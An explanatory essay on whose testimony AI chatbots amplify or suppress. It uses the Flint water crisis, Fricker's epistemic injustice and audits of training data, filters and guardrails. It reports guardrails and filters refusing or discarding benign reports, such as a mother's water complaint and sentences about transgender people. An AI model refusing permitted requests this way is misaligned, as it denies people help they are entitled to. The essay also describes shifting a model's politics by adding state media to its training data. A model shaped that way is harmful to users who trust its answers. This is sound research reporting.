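# Whose testimony AI chatbots amplify, soften or leave out

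## Testimony, credibility and how a chatbot answer is made

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no contact with the world apart from the text, images and measurements that people supply, so almost everything in their answers began as something a person told others. The answers convey some people's accounts at full strength, blur others and leave many out. Explaining why takes some philosophy, on what it means to believe or disbelieve a speaker, and some engineering, on the points at which a speaker's words can gain or lose influence.

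In philosophy, testimony is what someone tells others as true, in speech or writing, whether or not under oath. It includes reports of their own experience. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, showed how much everyday knowledge rests on other people's word by noting that many people have never seen a baby born, and few have made the observations behind the belief that the stars are immensely distant. Gelfert (2018) writes in *Testimony* that most philosophers accept this, and cites David Hume's remark that "there is no species of reasoning more common, more useful".

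Philosophers disagree about when a hearer may believe a speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reductionists require positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and those reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what people tell her unless she has reason to doubt it. Reductionists have trouble explaining why a traveller may trust a stranger's directions to the hotel, while non-reductionism seems to permit believing an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. Chatbot developers face the blogger problem on a very large scale, because they know almost nothing about most of the writers whose text they collect.

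### The residents of Flint

Flint, Michigan, is a city of about 100,000 people north-west of Detroit. In November 2011 Governor Rick Snyder declared a financial emergency there and replaced the elected officials with an appointed emergency manager. For decades the city had bought treated water from Detroit. The emergency manager decided to switch to the Flint River to save money, and on 25 April 2014 the city began pumping river water without the treatment that keeps lead pipes from corroding.

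Residents soon complained that the water was discoloured and foul-smelling, and they reported rashes, hair loss and vomiting. State officials assured them that it was safe. In March 2015 the city council voted to stop using the river, but the emergency manager refused. Meanwhile, the water system's sampling tended to miss lead because residents had to run their taps for five minutes the night before they drew a sample. According to Bridge Michigan, in July 2015 Curt Guyette, a reporter for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan, published a federal regulator's concerns about lead in Flint and the high readings from the home of a resident, LeeAnne Walters. A state spokesman replied that anyone worried about lead in Flint's water could "relax".

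Guyette and others then handed out 300 testing kits to residents and got 277 back. Researchers at Virginia Tech found more than 25 parts per billion of lead in over a tenth of the samples they analysed; the federal threshold for action is 15. In September a local paediatrician showed that the share of Flint children with elevated blood lead had nearly doubled since the switch, and in October the city went back to Detroit's water. In its *Final Report* (Davis, Kolb and colleagues, 2016), a task force appointed by the governor found "callous and dismissive responses to citizens' expressed concerns" and laid the blame primarily on the state.

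The residents could see, smell and feel that the water had changed, and they knew when. Their reports gave good grounds for believing that something had gone wrong in April 2014 and for testing the water properly. They could not taste lead, so establishing that it was there took a laboratory. On either philosophical view, the officials had enough to act on, because many households were describing the same change from the same date, and the test results that seemed to contradict them came from a faulty procedure.

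### Deficit, excess and injustice

The standard vocabulary for such cases comes from the British philosopher Miranda Fricker. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) argues that a hearer should match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that he is offering the truth. If she gives him less, he suffers a credibility deficit; if she gives him more, he has a credibility excess. In *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026) define the deficit as *r* − *c* when *c* is below *r*, where *r* is the speaker's reliability and *c* is the credibility she receives. For example, if a Flint resident is right about her tap water nine times in ten and an official treats her as right three times in ten, the deficit is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Nobody has such exact figures for a real speaker, but the notation shows that low credibility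 is not a deficit when the speaker's reliability is equally low.

In Flint, official sources also received too much credibility. Michigan Public's *Flint task force report says Gov. Snyder relied on bad information* (2016) reports that the governor's office kept relying on incorrect information from two state departments through months of citizens' complaints. Reporters made the same mistake. Steve Carmody of Michigan Radio told the Columbia Journalism Review that in May or June of 2014 he had accepted "Don't worry, it's safe" as an answer, and that he would regret it for the rest of his career.

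For Fricker, a credibility deficit is a testimonial injustice only when it is caused by prejudice about who the speaker is. She imagines an ethicist who looks up a colleague, finds him listed under medical sciences and gives little weight to his opinion on a question in ethics. He is in fact a fellow ethicist. Fricker thinks this error does him no injustice, even if the web search was hopelessly careless. Her contrasting case is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. An all-white jury convicts him of rape although he could not have dealt the blows with his disabled left arm. On Fricker's reading, the jurors sincerely find him guilty because prejudice has shaped their perception of him as a speaker.

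It is less clear than it looks whether Flint meets this test. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) treats it as a plain case of testimonial injustice. The credibility deficit is beyond dispute, but the prejudice has to be inferred. That inference is reasonable: Davis and colleagues wrote that, given the city's demographics, the implications for environmental injustice "cannot be ignored or dismissed". However, the way the state's environmental agency treated outside experts counts against explaining the deficit by identity alone. In a December 2015 letter quoted by the ACLU of Michigan, the task force described "aggressive dismissal, belittlement, and attempts to discredit" independent studies and the people behind them, as well as the public's concerns. An agency protecting its own record would have treated anyone in much the same way. Prejudice and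 self-protection may both have played a part. The same difficulty arises with software, where a deficit is easier to measure than its cause and philosophers dispute whether a machine can be prejudiced at all.

Fricker does not count a credibility excess as testimonial injustice in itself, except perhaps when a lifetime of excess leaves someone closed-minded. This is partly because she thinks credibility is not generally finite, so believing one person need not leave less belief for another. Her own courtroom example is an exception, since the jury could not believe both the defendant and his accuser. Quaresmini and colleagues identify a wider exception, where a ranking system distributes scarce attention and an unearned excess for some speakers can directly cause a deficit for others. Speakers also compete for space in a chatbot's answer, which has room for only a few hundred words and a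 handful of sources.

Hermeneutical injustice, Fricker's other kind, arises before anyone judges a speaker's credibility. It is an unfair lack of shared concepts that leaves a group unable to make its experience understood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives the example of post-partum depression before medicine recognised it. Women who had it met with suspicion from husbands, doctors and friends, who had no category for what they heard. Flint was mostly a different kind of case, because people needed no new concept to understand "The water is brown and it stinks."

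The American philosopher Kristie Dotson shifts the focus from credibility to silence in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011), which examines how audiences fail the speakers who depend on them. In testimonial quieting, the audience does not recognise the speaker as a knower. Officials who treat a resident's report as a matter for the press office have not weighed it, as they would have to do even to conclude that she was mistaken. When a radio station took up the story about lead in July 2015, one state employee wrote to another that it was apparently "going to be a thing now".

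In testimonial smothering, a speaker holds back her testimony because she expects not to be heard. *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, by Joly Chock and Matheson, defines it as holding back because there is a reasonable risk that the audience will misunderstand or misapply the speaker's words. *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts* applies the idea to patients who don't tell their clinicians about a history of abuse. In Flint, it would describe a resident who stopped phoning the water department after being reassured for the third time. Smothering is the hardest of these wrongs to study because testimony that nobody gave doesn't appear in any archive or training corpus.

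### From a forum post to an answer

Imagine a town like Flint today. A resident writes on a neighbourhood forum that since the town changed its water supply, her tap has run orange, the water smells of sewage and her son has a rash. Months later, a stranger asks a chatbot whether the water there is safe. Between her post and the answer, her report may be amplified, or given more weight than one household's word would normally have. It may also be discounted, dropped, or smoothed over, so that the answer keeps the subject but blurs what she said about it.

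Developers begin by collecting text. They run crawlers, programs that follow links across the web and copy the pages they reach, and they add books, computer code and licensed archives. Crawlers usually can't reach a forum behind a login or a speech at a public meeting that nobody wrote up. If a local paper quotes a forum post and forty other sites copy the story, the same few sentences enter the collection forty-one times. The date of the crawl also affects what is collected. *Environmental Justice?* (Jackson, 2017) documents that local outlets in Flint warned of the problem early and national media came late. One of his explanations, according to the Shorenstein Center (2017), which published the study, is a tendency to act only after doctors and scientists have verified harm. A crawl in early 2015 would probably have picked up Flint's complaints mainly from the local press.

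Developers then filter the raw crawl, because it is full of advertising, garbled text and pornography. A pretraining filter may be a list of words that disqualify a page, or a classifier, which is a small model that scores each page for quality or offensiveness and discards those that miss a cut-off. The resident's post is short, with two spelling mistakes and a swear word about the smell, so a filter might discard it and keep the utility's press release, which has none of these faults. Developers also remove duplicates, which would cut the forty-one copies of the newspaper story to one or a few.

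In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. At each step, the training procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. Suppose the words "the town's water is" occur a hundred times in otherwise similar passages, followed by "safe" in ninety and "foul" in ten. The average loss is lowest when the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.9 and "foul" 0.1. All ninety may come from one press officer and the ten from ten separate households, but the loss does not correct for that. Real models also pick up cues about who is speaking and in what kind of document, so a question in the residents' own words can draw out the residents' version.

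A pretrained model continues text, so developers have to train it further before it answers questions helpfully. They first show it sample conversations, then apply preference tuning, in which human or machine raters compare two answers to the same question and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. One answer about the town might describe orange water and a child's rash. Another might read "some residents have raised concerns, while officials state that the supply meets standards". If raters tend to favour the calmer answer, the model learns to soften such reports. Raters who prefer vivid detail would shift it towards answers like the first, and it might then present one family's experience as the whole town's.

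The remaining stages take place during use. Guardrails, which are separate models that label prompts or answers as unsafe, check what goes into the chatbot and what comes out. A mother who types that the water is poisoning her children may trigger a classifier meant to catch requests about poisons. If it does, the system returns a stock refusal without passing her report to the chatbot.

The operator, the company or public body that offers the chatbot to its own users, also writes instructions that the model receives before every conversation. A water utility could tell it to answer only from the utility's published notices. A tenants' association might tell it to start from residents' accounts and help them file complaints. The same model would then discount a resident's account on one website and amplify it on the other.

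Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which the system turns the question into a search, fetches pages, ranks them and passes extracts from the top pages to the model. A page ranked just below the cut-off contributes nothing to the answer, however accurate it is. If such a chatbot had existed in July 2015, its answer about Flint would have depended heavily on whether the search returned Guyette's story or the spokesman's assurance.

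Finally, the model writes the reply token by token, drawing on the operator's instructions, the retrieved extracts, the conversation so far and the parameters it learned in training. "Residents reported" and "residents claimed" assign different credibility to the same people, and an answer that opens with the official test results and mentions the orange water only in its last line gives residents' accounts less weight than the tests. People then publish chatbot answers online, where crawlers find them. Kay and colleagues describe the danger as a feedback loop, in which dominant narratives become more prominent with each round and marginalised voices less so.

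### Text by a group, text about it and reports from its members

Studies of these stages often conflate three things that need separate treatment. Text by a group is what its members wrote, such as the forum posts of Flint's residents. Text about a group may come from anyone, and includes the task force's findings, the national news stories and the philosophical papers that use Flint as an example. A report in the conversation is what a person tells the chatbot while using it, such as "My water has turned orange. What should I do?"

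A corpus can contain a great deal of writing about Flint and very little by its residents, and the difference is easy to miss. Even writers who sympathize with the residents can misreport what happened. Kay and colleagues side firmly with them but attribute the switch to the river to the city council. According to lawyers for Concerned Pastors for Social Action, which sued over the water in 2016, the council had voted in March 2013 to join a new pipeline, and the emergency manager later chose the river as a stopgap. Anna Clark complained in Boston Review in February 2016 that statements from the governor and the former manager had muddled this point. A model trained only on what others wrote about Flint could repeat the error and blame the residents' own representatives for a decision that a state appointee made. News stories are harder to classify because they may quote residents at length,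 but the reporter still chooses the quotations.

A report made in conversation never passes through the crawl or the pretraining filter. It reaches the model only in the prompt, alongside the operator's instructions and any retrieved pages. This is also the situation closest to the one Fricker had in mind, since it has a speaker and something in the position of a hearer. Evidence about text by a group, text about a group, or reports made in conversation does not automatically apply to the other two. An experiment showing that a filter discards pages in a certain dialect is evidence about text by a group. If researchers ask a model to describe the people of a poor city and count the stereotypes, they learn how it handles text about a group. To find out whether the model treats a resident's report as credible, they have to give it her report, change only the clues to who she is, and compare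 the replies.

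## Whose writing fills the training data

A short formula explains why a model that meets ninety passages calling the water safe and ten calling it foul learns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the phrase "the town's water is" occurs *n* times in similar passages, and "safe" follows it *k* times. If the model gives "safe" the probability *p*, and every other word counts as a single alternative, its average loss on those passages is

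−(*k*/*n*) log *p* − (1 − *k*/*n*) log(1 − *p*)

The minimum is at *p* = *k*/*n*. Suppose nine households each post that the water is foul, and the utility publishes one notice calling it safe. The best value for "safe" is then 1/10. If a thousand websites carry the notice, the best value becomes 1,000/1,009, or about 0.99. The figure would be the same if a thousand residents had each tested their own tap and reported it safe. Anyone weighing testimony would trust the thousand tests far more, because copies of the notice repeat any mistake in the original.

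Real models also generalise from patterns, which can correct some errors. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely matched frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability and the wrong ones the other half. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0%. When a single false rule produced all the errors, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, and about half of the shortfall disappeared once Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. The models had no preference for the truth over a consistent falsehood. (One other false rule, built differently, did lose ground, and Krestnikov has no measured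 explanation for that.)

Maths problems are very different from questions about tap water, and these models are much smaller than a commercial chatbot. The contrast still matters for testimony, because independent witnesses tend to make different mistakes, while an official line is the same everywhere.

Uniform wording has a second advantage. If sixty posts by residents are split evenly between "orange", "brown" and "foul", and forty copies of a notice use "safe", a model that matches these frequencies gives "safe" a probability of 0.4 and each of the complaints 0.2. If the developer has set the chatbot to pick the most likely word, it will write "safe", although most of the passages are complaints.

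Repeating a claim can also influence a model after training. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave conflicting passages to 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models favored information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference.

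### Languages and their speakers

Estimates of how much of the web is in each language differ widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) lists English as the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, estimates the share of web pages and puts English at only 20% and Chinese at 19%. Estimates also depend heavily on which sites they include. OBDILCI's own figure for Chinese falls to 2.8% for the million most visited sites.

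Roy and Roy (2026) report in *Structural Silence* that Bengali has roughly 285 million speakers, nearly 4% of humanity, but makes up less than 0.5% of web content. OBDILCI puts Bengali's share at 1.5% of all pages and 0.3% on the most visited sites, so Roy and Roy's figure may describe the popular web better than the web as a whole.

Training data can contain a larger share of English than the web does. *MrBERT* (2026), which describes a model for analysing text, reports that English supplied 4.12 trillion of the model's 6.11 trillion training tokens, or 67%, and that every other human language on the list is European. The model was built mainly for European languages, so its mix can't show which languages a chatbot is trained on. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) points out that neither OpenAI nor Google discloses the languages in its training data, so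 the figures for the best-known chatbots are missing.

The numbers are smaller still for African languages. Many developers start from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls the web and gives the results away. Swahili and Hausa are among the three African languages with the most speakers, but two papers reviewed in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) class both as low-resource, with less than 0.1% of Common Crawl each. Somali has 25 million speakers, about as many as Dutch, and *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) counts some 505 million Somali tokens in a large multilingual corpus. The MrBERT mix has 46 billion Dutch tokens, around ninety times as many, though the two counts come from different corpora and split text into tokens differently. The same caution applies to Roy and Roy's ratio of 67 English tokens to every Bengali one, which compares a corpus of Indian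 languages with a separate English corpus.

Tokens hold less text in some scripts than in others. Developers designed the standard methods for splitting text into tokens around Latin letters, and these methods break Bengali words into fragments. In Roy and Roy's illustration, the programming error "list index out of range" takes five tokens in English and thirteen in Bengali. A Bengali corpus with as many tokens as an English one would therefore contain fewer statements, and a model would have to piece together their meaning from smaller fragments.

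A language's presence on the web evidently depends on more than its number of speakers. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) notes that Javanese, with more than 69 million speakers, has a minimal presence on the platforms that supply training data for language models, while Icelandic, with about 320,000, has a disproportionately large one. The paper compares the offline strength of 7,613 languages with their presence online and classes 27% as "Invisible Giants", meaning strong offline and nearly absent online. "Giants" is an overstatement for most of these roughly two thousand languages. A language only had to score above the median to count as strong, and only a few hundred languages have as many as a million speakers, so most of the group must be much smaller than Javanese.

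English speakers can be just as absent from the training data. The English part of C4, a widely used corpus drawn from Common Crawl, leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news outlets such as the New York Times, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). The residents of Flint wrote in English, the best-represented language, but few of them wrote for any of these sources.

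### State-coordinated text, from the web to the answer

Governments can decide who publishes in a language and how much they publish. In the Nature paper *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the effect on language models through six studies, most of them about China.

The researchers began with CulturaX, an open training corpus that combines five web-crawl collections. It contains 189.5 million Chinese-language documents, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's companion website. They compared each document with two bodies of state-coordinated text: news articles that follow a state script, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app of the Chinese Communist Party. They scored the overlap in five-word runs from 0 to 1 and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a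 match. Two articles of equal length that shared a fifth of their five-word runs would score about 0.2.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the corpus, which is about 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate was as high as 24%, for terms referring to the party's plenary meetings. A match is not necessarily an endorsement, since a critic who quotes a communiqué at length would also pass the threshold. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest came from elsewhere on the web, where a reader, or a developer choosing which sites to trust, would have had little reason to suspect an official origin.

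Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI or Anthropic trained on CulturaX. The researchers therefore looked for traces of state-coordinated text in five commercial models from the GPT and Claude families. They gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases and compared the continuations with the real endings. According to the companion page *Memorization Evidence*, they used 1,000 phrases from state-coordinated media and 1,000 from ordinary Chinese web text. The models completed the state phrases 3 to 10% of the time, at least as often as the ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the models were trained on such text, probably many times over, but it does not establish that the text changed their answers.

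To test this, the team took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta with little or no Chinese state media in its training data, and continued its pretraining on scripted news, other state-controlled news, or general Chinese web text. After as few as 6,400 scripted documents, the model's answers to Chinese-language questions about China's politics were more pro-government than the unmodified model's nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if the training had no effect. After 64,000 documents, the change was clear in individual answers. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model agreed that it was, while the retrained one replied that "China is a democratic country". The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with scripts similar to Chinese, such as Japanese.

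Of the six studies, only this one shows training text causing a change in answers, because the researchers chose what to add and compared the result with the same model without the added text. The effect may be smaller in a commercial model. The researchers warn, in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, that recently added documents influence a model more than others do. In a commercial model's training data, the same kind of text is scattered among trillions of tokens, along with far more Chinese writing of other kinds.

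Researchers who can't retrain a commercial model can still test it by asking the same questions in two languages. Nine annotators compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions without knowing which answer came from a Chinese prompt. They judged the Chinese one more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. On questions unrelated to China, their choices were no different from chance, so the model was not simply more positive in Chinese overall. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that when the team used language models as judges, the figure ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet's answers to 88.2% for Claude Opus's. According to *Model Audit*, another companion page, Claude Opus judged both Claude models, so the highest figure comes from a model comparing its own answers. A further audit found the same tendency using questions that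 real users had put to chatbots.

The language of the prompt clearly changed the answers in these audits, but the evidence that training data caused the difference is correlational. A company's preference tuning might differ between Chinese and English, for instance, and that could produce a similar gap. The training-data explanation is more convincing because the Llama experiment produced the same pattern that the audits then found, a larger effect in Chinese than in English.

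The last study widened the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English, while in countries with a free press there was little difference. This too is a correlation, as the authors say. Countries with tightly controlled media may also be poorer and have less text online, and a model's weaker performance in their languages could affect its answers or the machine translations the judges compared.

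The original audits used models that the companies have since retired. According to *Model Audit*, the team has repeated the Chinese comparison on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and all nine were more favourable in Chinese.

The researchers report no evidence that governments were trying to influence language models, and one of them, Margaret Roberts, told UC San Diego that the results do not show AI companies trying to please those governments either. Propaganda and censorship aimed at a country's own citizens are enough to produce this effect, which makes it a clear case of structural bias, meaning bias that comes from how a system works, whether or not anyone intends it. The researchers expect governments to try to influence the models in future, if they are not already doing so.

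The chatbot's user no longer sees the source. "Large language models separate the message from the messenger," Brandon Stewart, the paper's corresponding author, said in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026). Someone who opens a party newspaper can discount what it prints. When a chatbot repeats the same sentence, it carries the chatbot's authority, which gives the party a credibility excess that its newspaper would not have had.

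The experiment also measures only the effect of what a controlled press publishes, not the effect of what goes unpublished. Waight and her colleagues could add scripted news to a model's training data and measure the difference, but nobody can add the articles that editors rejected or the complaints that citizens thought it wiser not to voice.

### Removing copies

Developers routinely remove duplicates before training, a step called deduplication, and Common Crawl publishes estimates of the duplicates in its own archives. Exact duplicates are easy to find. To find near-duplicates, a program typically splits each document into short runs of words and, when two documents share most of their runs, discards one of them. In the example of the utility's notice, deduplication would reduce the thousand copies to one, and the best value for "safe" would fall from 0.99 back to 0.1.

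State-coordinated text is harder to filter out. Waight and her colleagues found millions of matches in CulturaX even though its builders had already removed near-duplicates. Deduplication software treats a newspaper article with three official paragraphs and seven of the paper's own as a new document. Lowering the similarity threshold would catch such articles, but it would also remove independent reporting that quotes official statements, even to refute them. Blocking government and news sites would miss most of the matches, because only 12% came from those sites.

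Deduplication can also remove people's testimony. If three hundred households each sign and post the same letter about their water, the program keeps one copy, but if the utility rewords its reassurance every month for a year, the program keeps all twelve versions. The number of distinct texts is a better guide to the number of speakers than the raw count, but it undercounts people who use the same wording.

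### Auditing in several languages

Asking the same question in several languages is easy and works on models whose makers disclose nothing, but it can miss a model that has the same slant in every language. When DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, answered questions about China, its Chinese answer was more favourable than its English one only 59% of the time, because the English answers were already strongly favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* exposed this slant by comparing models directly in the same language. Varying the script also helps. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) put 1,200 questions to two models in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Mainland China uses the simplified script and Taiwan the traditional one, so differences between answers in the two scripts may reflect who writes in each script more than the language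 itself.

The results of such audits depend on who judges the answers. The newer audits use panels of language models, several of which were also under test. They also leave out any question that the audited model refused to answer in either language. Many of the data sets on which developers test their models barely include languages other than English. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600 conversations from a widely used collection of chats and found that 76.3% were in English, the language of an estimated 25.9% of internet users. The sample had one conversation each in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian.

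Even a good audit can only identify a difference, and correcting it requires changing the data or the training. Comparing languages also would not have revealed anything about Flint, where the residents and the officials who dismissed them both spoke English.

### Adding data, and communities that refuse

Developers can also collect more text in languages their data lacks. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) was by far the largest public multilingual data set of its kind when it was released. It has two to three times as much non-English text as some comparable collections. But the amount per language is still very uneven, ranging from about a billion tokens to hundreds of billions even among a handful of European languages.

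Common Crawl has asked speakers to send in addresses of websites in their own languages. By September 2025, 67 people had contributed 4,700 new addresses, according to Vaughan, an engineer there, a small number beside the billions of pages the organisation crawls. Its language-identification software recognises 160 languages, and a page in any other is likely to go unlabelled or get the wrong label. In February 2026 the organisation released *CommonLID* (2026), a test of such software in 109 languages that it developed with language communities. Once pages have been collected, they still need to be cleaned and documented. SomaliWeb notes that the big multilingual collections already include Somali, but that nobody had published a clean, documented corpus ready for others to use.

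Adding training text in a language means adding text from whoever is able to publish in it. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that all three kinds of Chinese text added in the Llama experiment, including general web text, made the model more favourable to the government. Scripted news had the strongest effect. A developer who doubled the amount of Turkmen in a corpus by crawling more of Turkmenistan's websites would probably improve the model's grammar but also strengthen the government's version of events in its answers.

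Some communities do not want their knowledge collected at all. They may reserve certain stories for particular people or seasons, or object to paying for a product that a company built from their own recordings. Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern the collection and use of data about themselves, their lands and their languages. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, developed speech recognition for its language from recordings that speakers contributed. It licenses this material on terms that draw on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, rather than releasing it for anyone to use. Khanna and Li similarly argue that communities should govern their own data sets and receive a share of the money that companies make from them.

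Crawlers are poorly suited to such wishes. Common Crawl accepts that content belongs "in the end to their respective linguistic communities", and it obeys the standard file that website owners can use to turn crawlers away. But the owner is often a museum, a university or a church. Khanna and Li observe that language technology still relies heavily on translations and grammars that missionaries wrote in colonial times, and the peoples described have no say over the servers that now hold these texts. If a community withholds its own texts, a model may therefore describe it entirely in outsiders' words. In a table of token counts, the community's resulting low share of the corpus looks the same as neglect, and a developer who collected more text to raise it would be overriding the community's decision.

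## Filters, guardrails and refusals that act on some groups more than others

Developers use pretraining filters to remove pornography, abuse and junk, but the filters also remove people's accounts of their own lives, and they remove accounts from some groups more often than from others. Guardrails and refusals can then suppress the same subjects when somebody uses the chatbot.

### How a filter decides

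A blocklist, the crudest kind of filter, ignores what the rest of a page is about. The Google engineers who built C4 used a list of over 400 words. According to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, engineers at the photo agency Shutterstock had compiled it to clean up search suggestions. It includes "sex", so it also matches pages about sex discrimination. Another well-known list, HateBase, collects hateful terms. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran a refined version of HateBase over web pages, and "married to" was one of the five most common matches.

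A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. In a simplified version, every word has a weight *w*, and the program adds the weights to a constant *b* and turns the sum into a probability:

P(toxic) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + Σ*w*))

Suppose *b* is −3, "hell" has a weight of 2, and "lesbians" has a weight of 2.5 because many of the abusive comments in the training data attacked lesbians. All other words have a weight of 0. "We are two teachers and the rent is hell" then scores 27%. The same sentence with "lesbians" in place of "teachers" scores 82%, so a filter that discards everything above 80% removes it. Real classifiers take more account of context, but Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) note in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* that skewed training data makes classifiers associate the names of groups with harm too often.

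Quality classifiers score text for quality rather than harm. OpenAI trained GPT-3's classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages recommended by Reddit users from the ordinary web, and discarded pages that resembled the approved sources too little. The makers of FineWeb-Edu, a more recent corpus, had a large language model rate pages for educational value, then trained a small model to reproduce the ratings (*Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, 2025). Such filters can give a group's writing low scores without reacting to the group's name, because its members write in a different style or about different subjects. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-3's filter favoured writing from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas, though these characteristics explained only a small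 part of the variation in scores.

### The C4 audit

Dodge, Sap and colleagues published the first large audit of a blocklist in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). They compared C4 with a version built without its blocklist, and sorted a random 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics.

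Pointwise mutual information, log [P(mention and deletion) / (P(mention) × P(deletion))], measures how strongly the mention of a group was associated with deletion. It is zero when the two are unrelated and positive when they occur together more often than by chance. Words for sexual orientations scored higher than words for races and ethnicities. In a hand-checked sample, 22% of the deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these documents were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also deleted discussions of same-sex marriage.

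In the audit's best-known figures, the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. A classifier trained on tweets and census data assigned the dialects, and later work casts doubt on its labels. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language, the paper's name for the dialect, to read documents that this classifier had picked out of C4. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of documents where the classifier was 50 to 60% confident, but in only 23.0% where it was over 90% confident. Many documents were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% is therefore the share of pages removed among those the classifier associates with Black Americans, and a good share of those pages are not anyone's speech.

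### Four filters and three guardrails

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) is the broadest audit so far. The team took 102,727 English documents from one Common Crawl archive and picked out sentences that mention a gender or nationality, either directly or by naming a person whose details are in Wikidata, a public database. They ran two word lists (Shutterstock's and HateBase) and two classifiers over these sentences. One classifier comes from the open corpus Dolma, and the other, HateBERT, was trained on text from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. The team also tested three guardrails: Meta's Llama Guard 3, the research model MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

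The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged. HateBERT is left out because it flagged less than half a percent in each of these groups.

| Sentences mentioning | Shutterstock list | HateBase | Dolma | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
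| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Non-binary people | 66.9 | 5.4 | 18.6 | 18.9 | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Western Europe | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
| Central America | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

The Shutterstock list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, and flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. But HateBase and Dolma flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people less often than mentions of men. These figures only partly support the paper's conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups.

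Two linguistics students, both interns, then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The Dolma classifier flagged one sentence that explains how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. The students' most common reasons for keeping a sentence were that it contained practical information (76 cases) or a political viewpoint (54). They cited first-person testimony in 16 cases.

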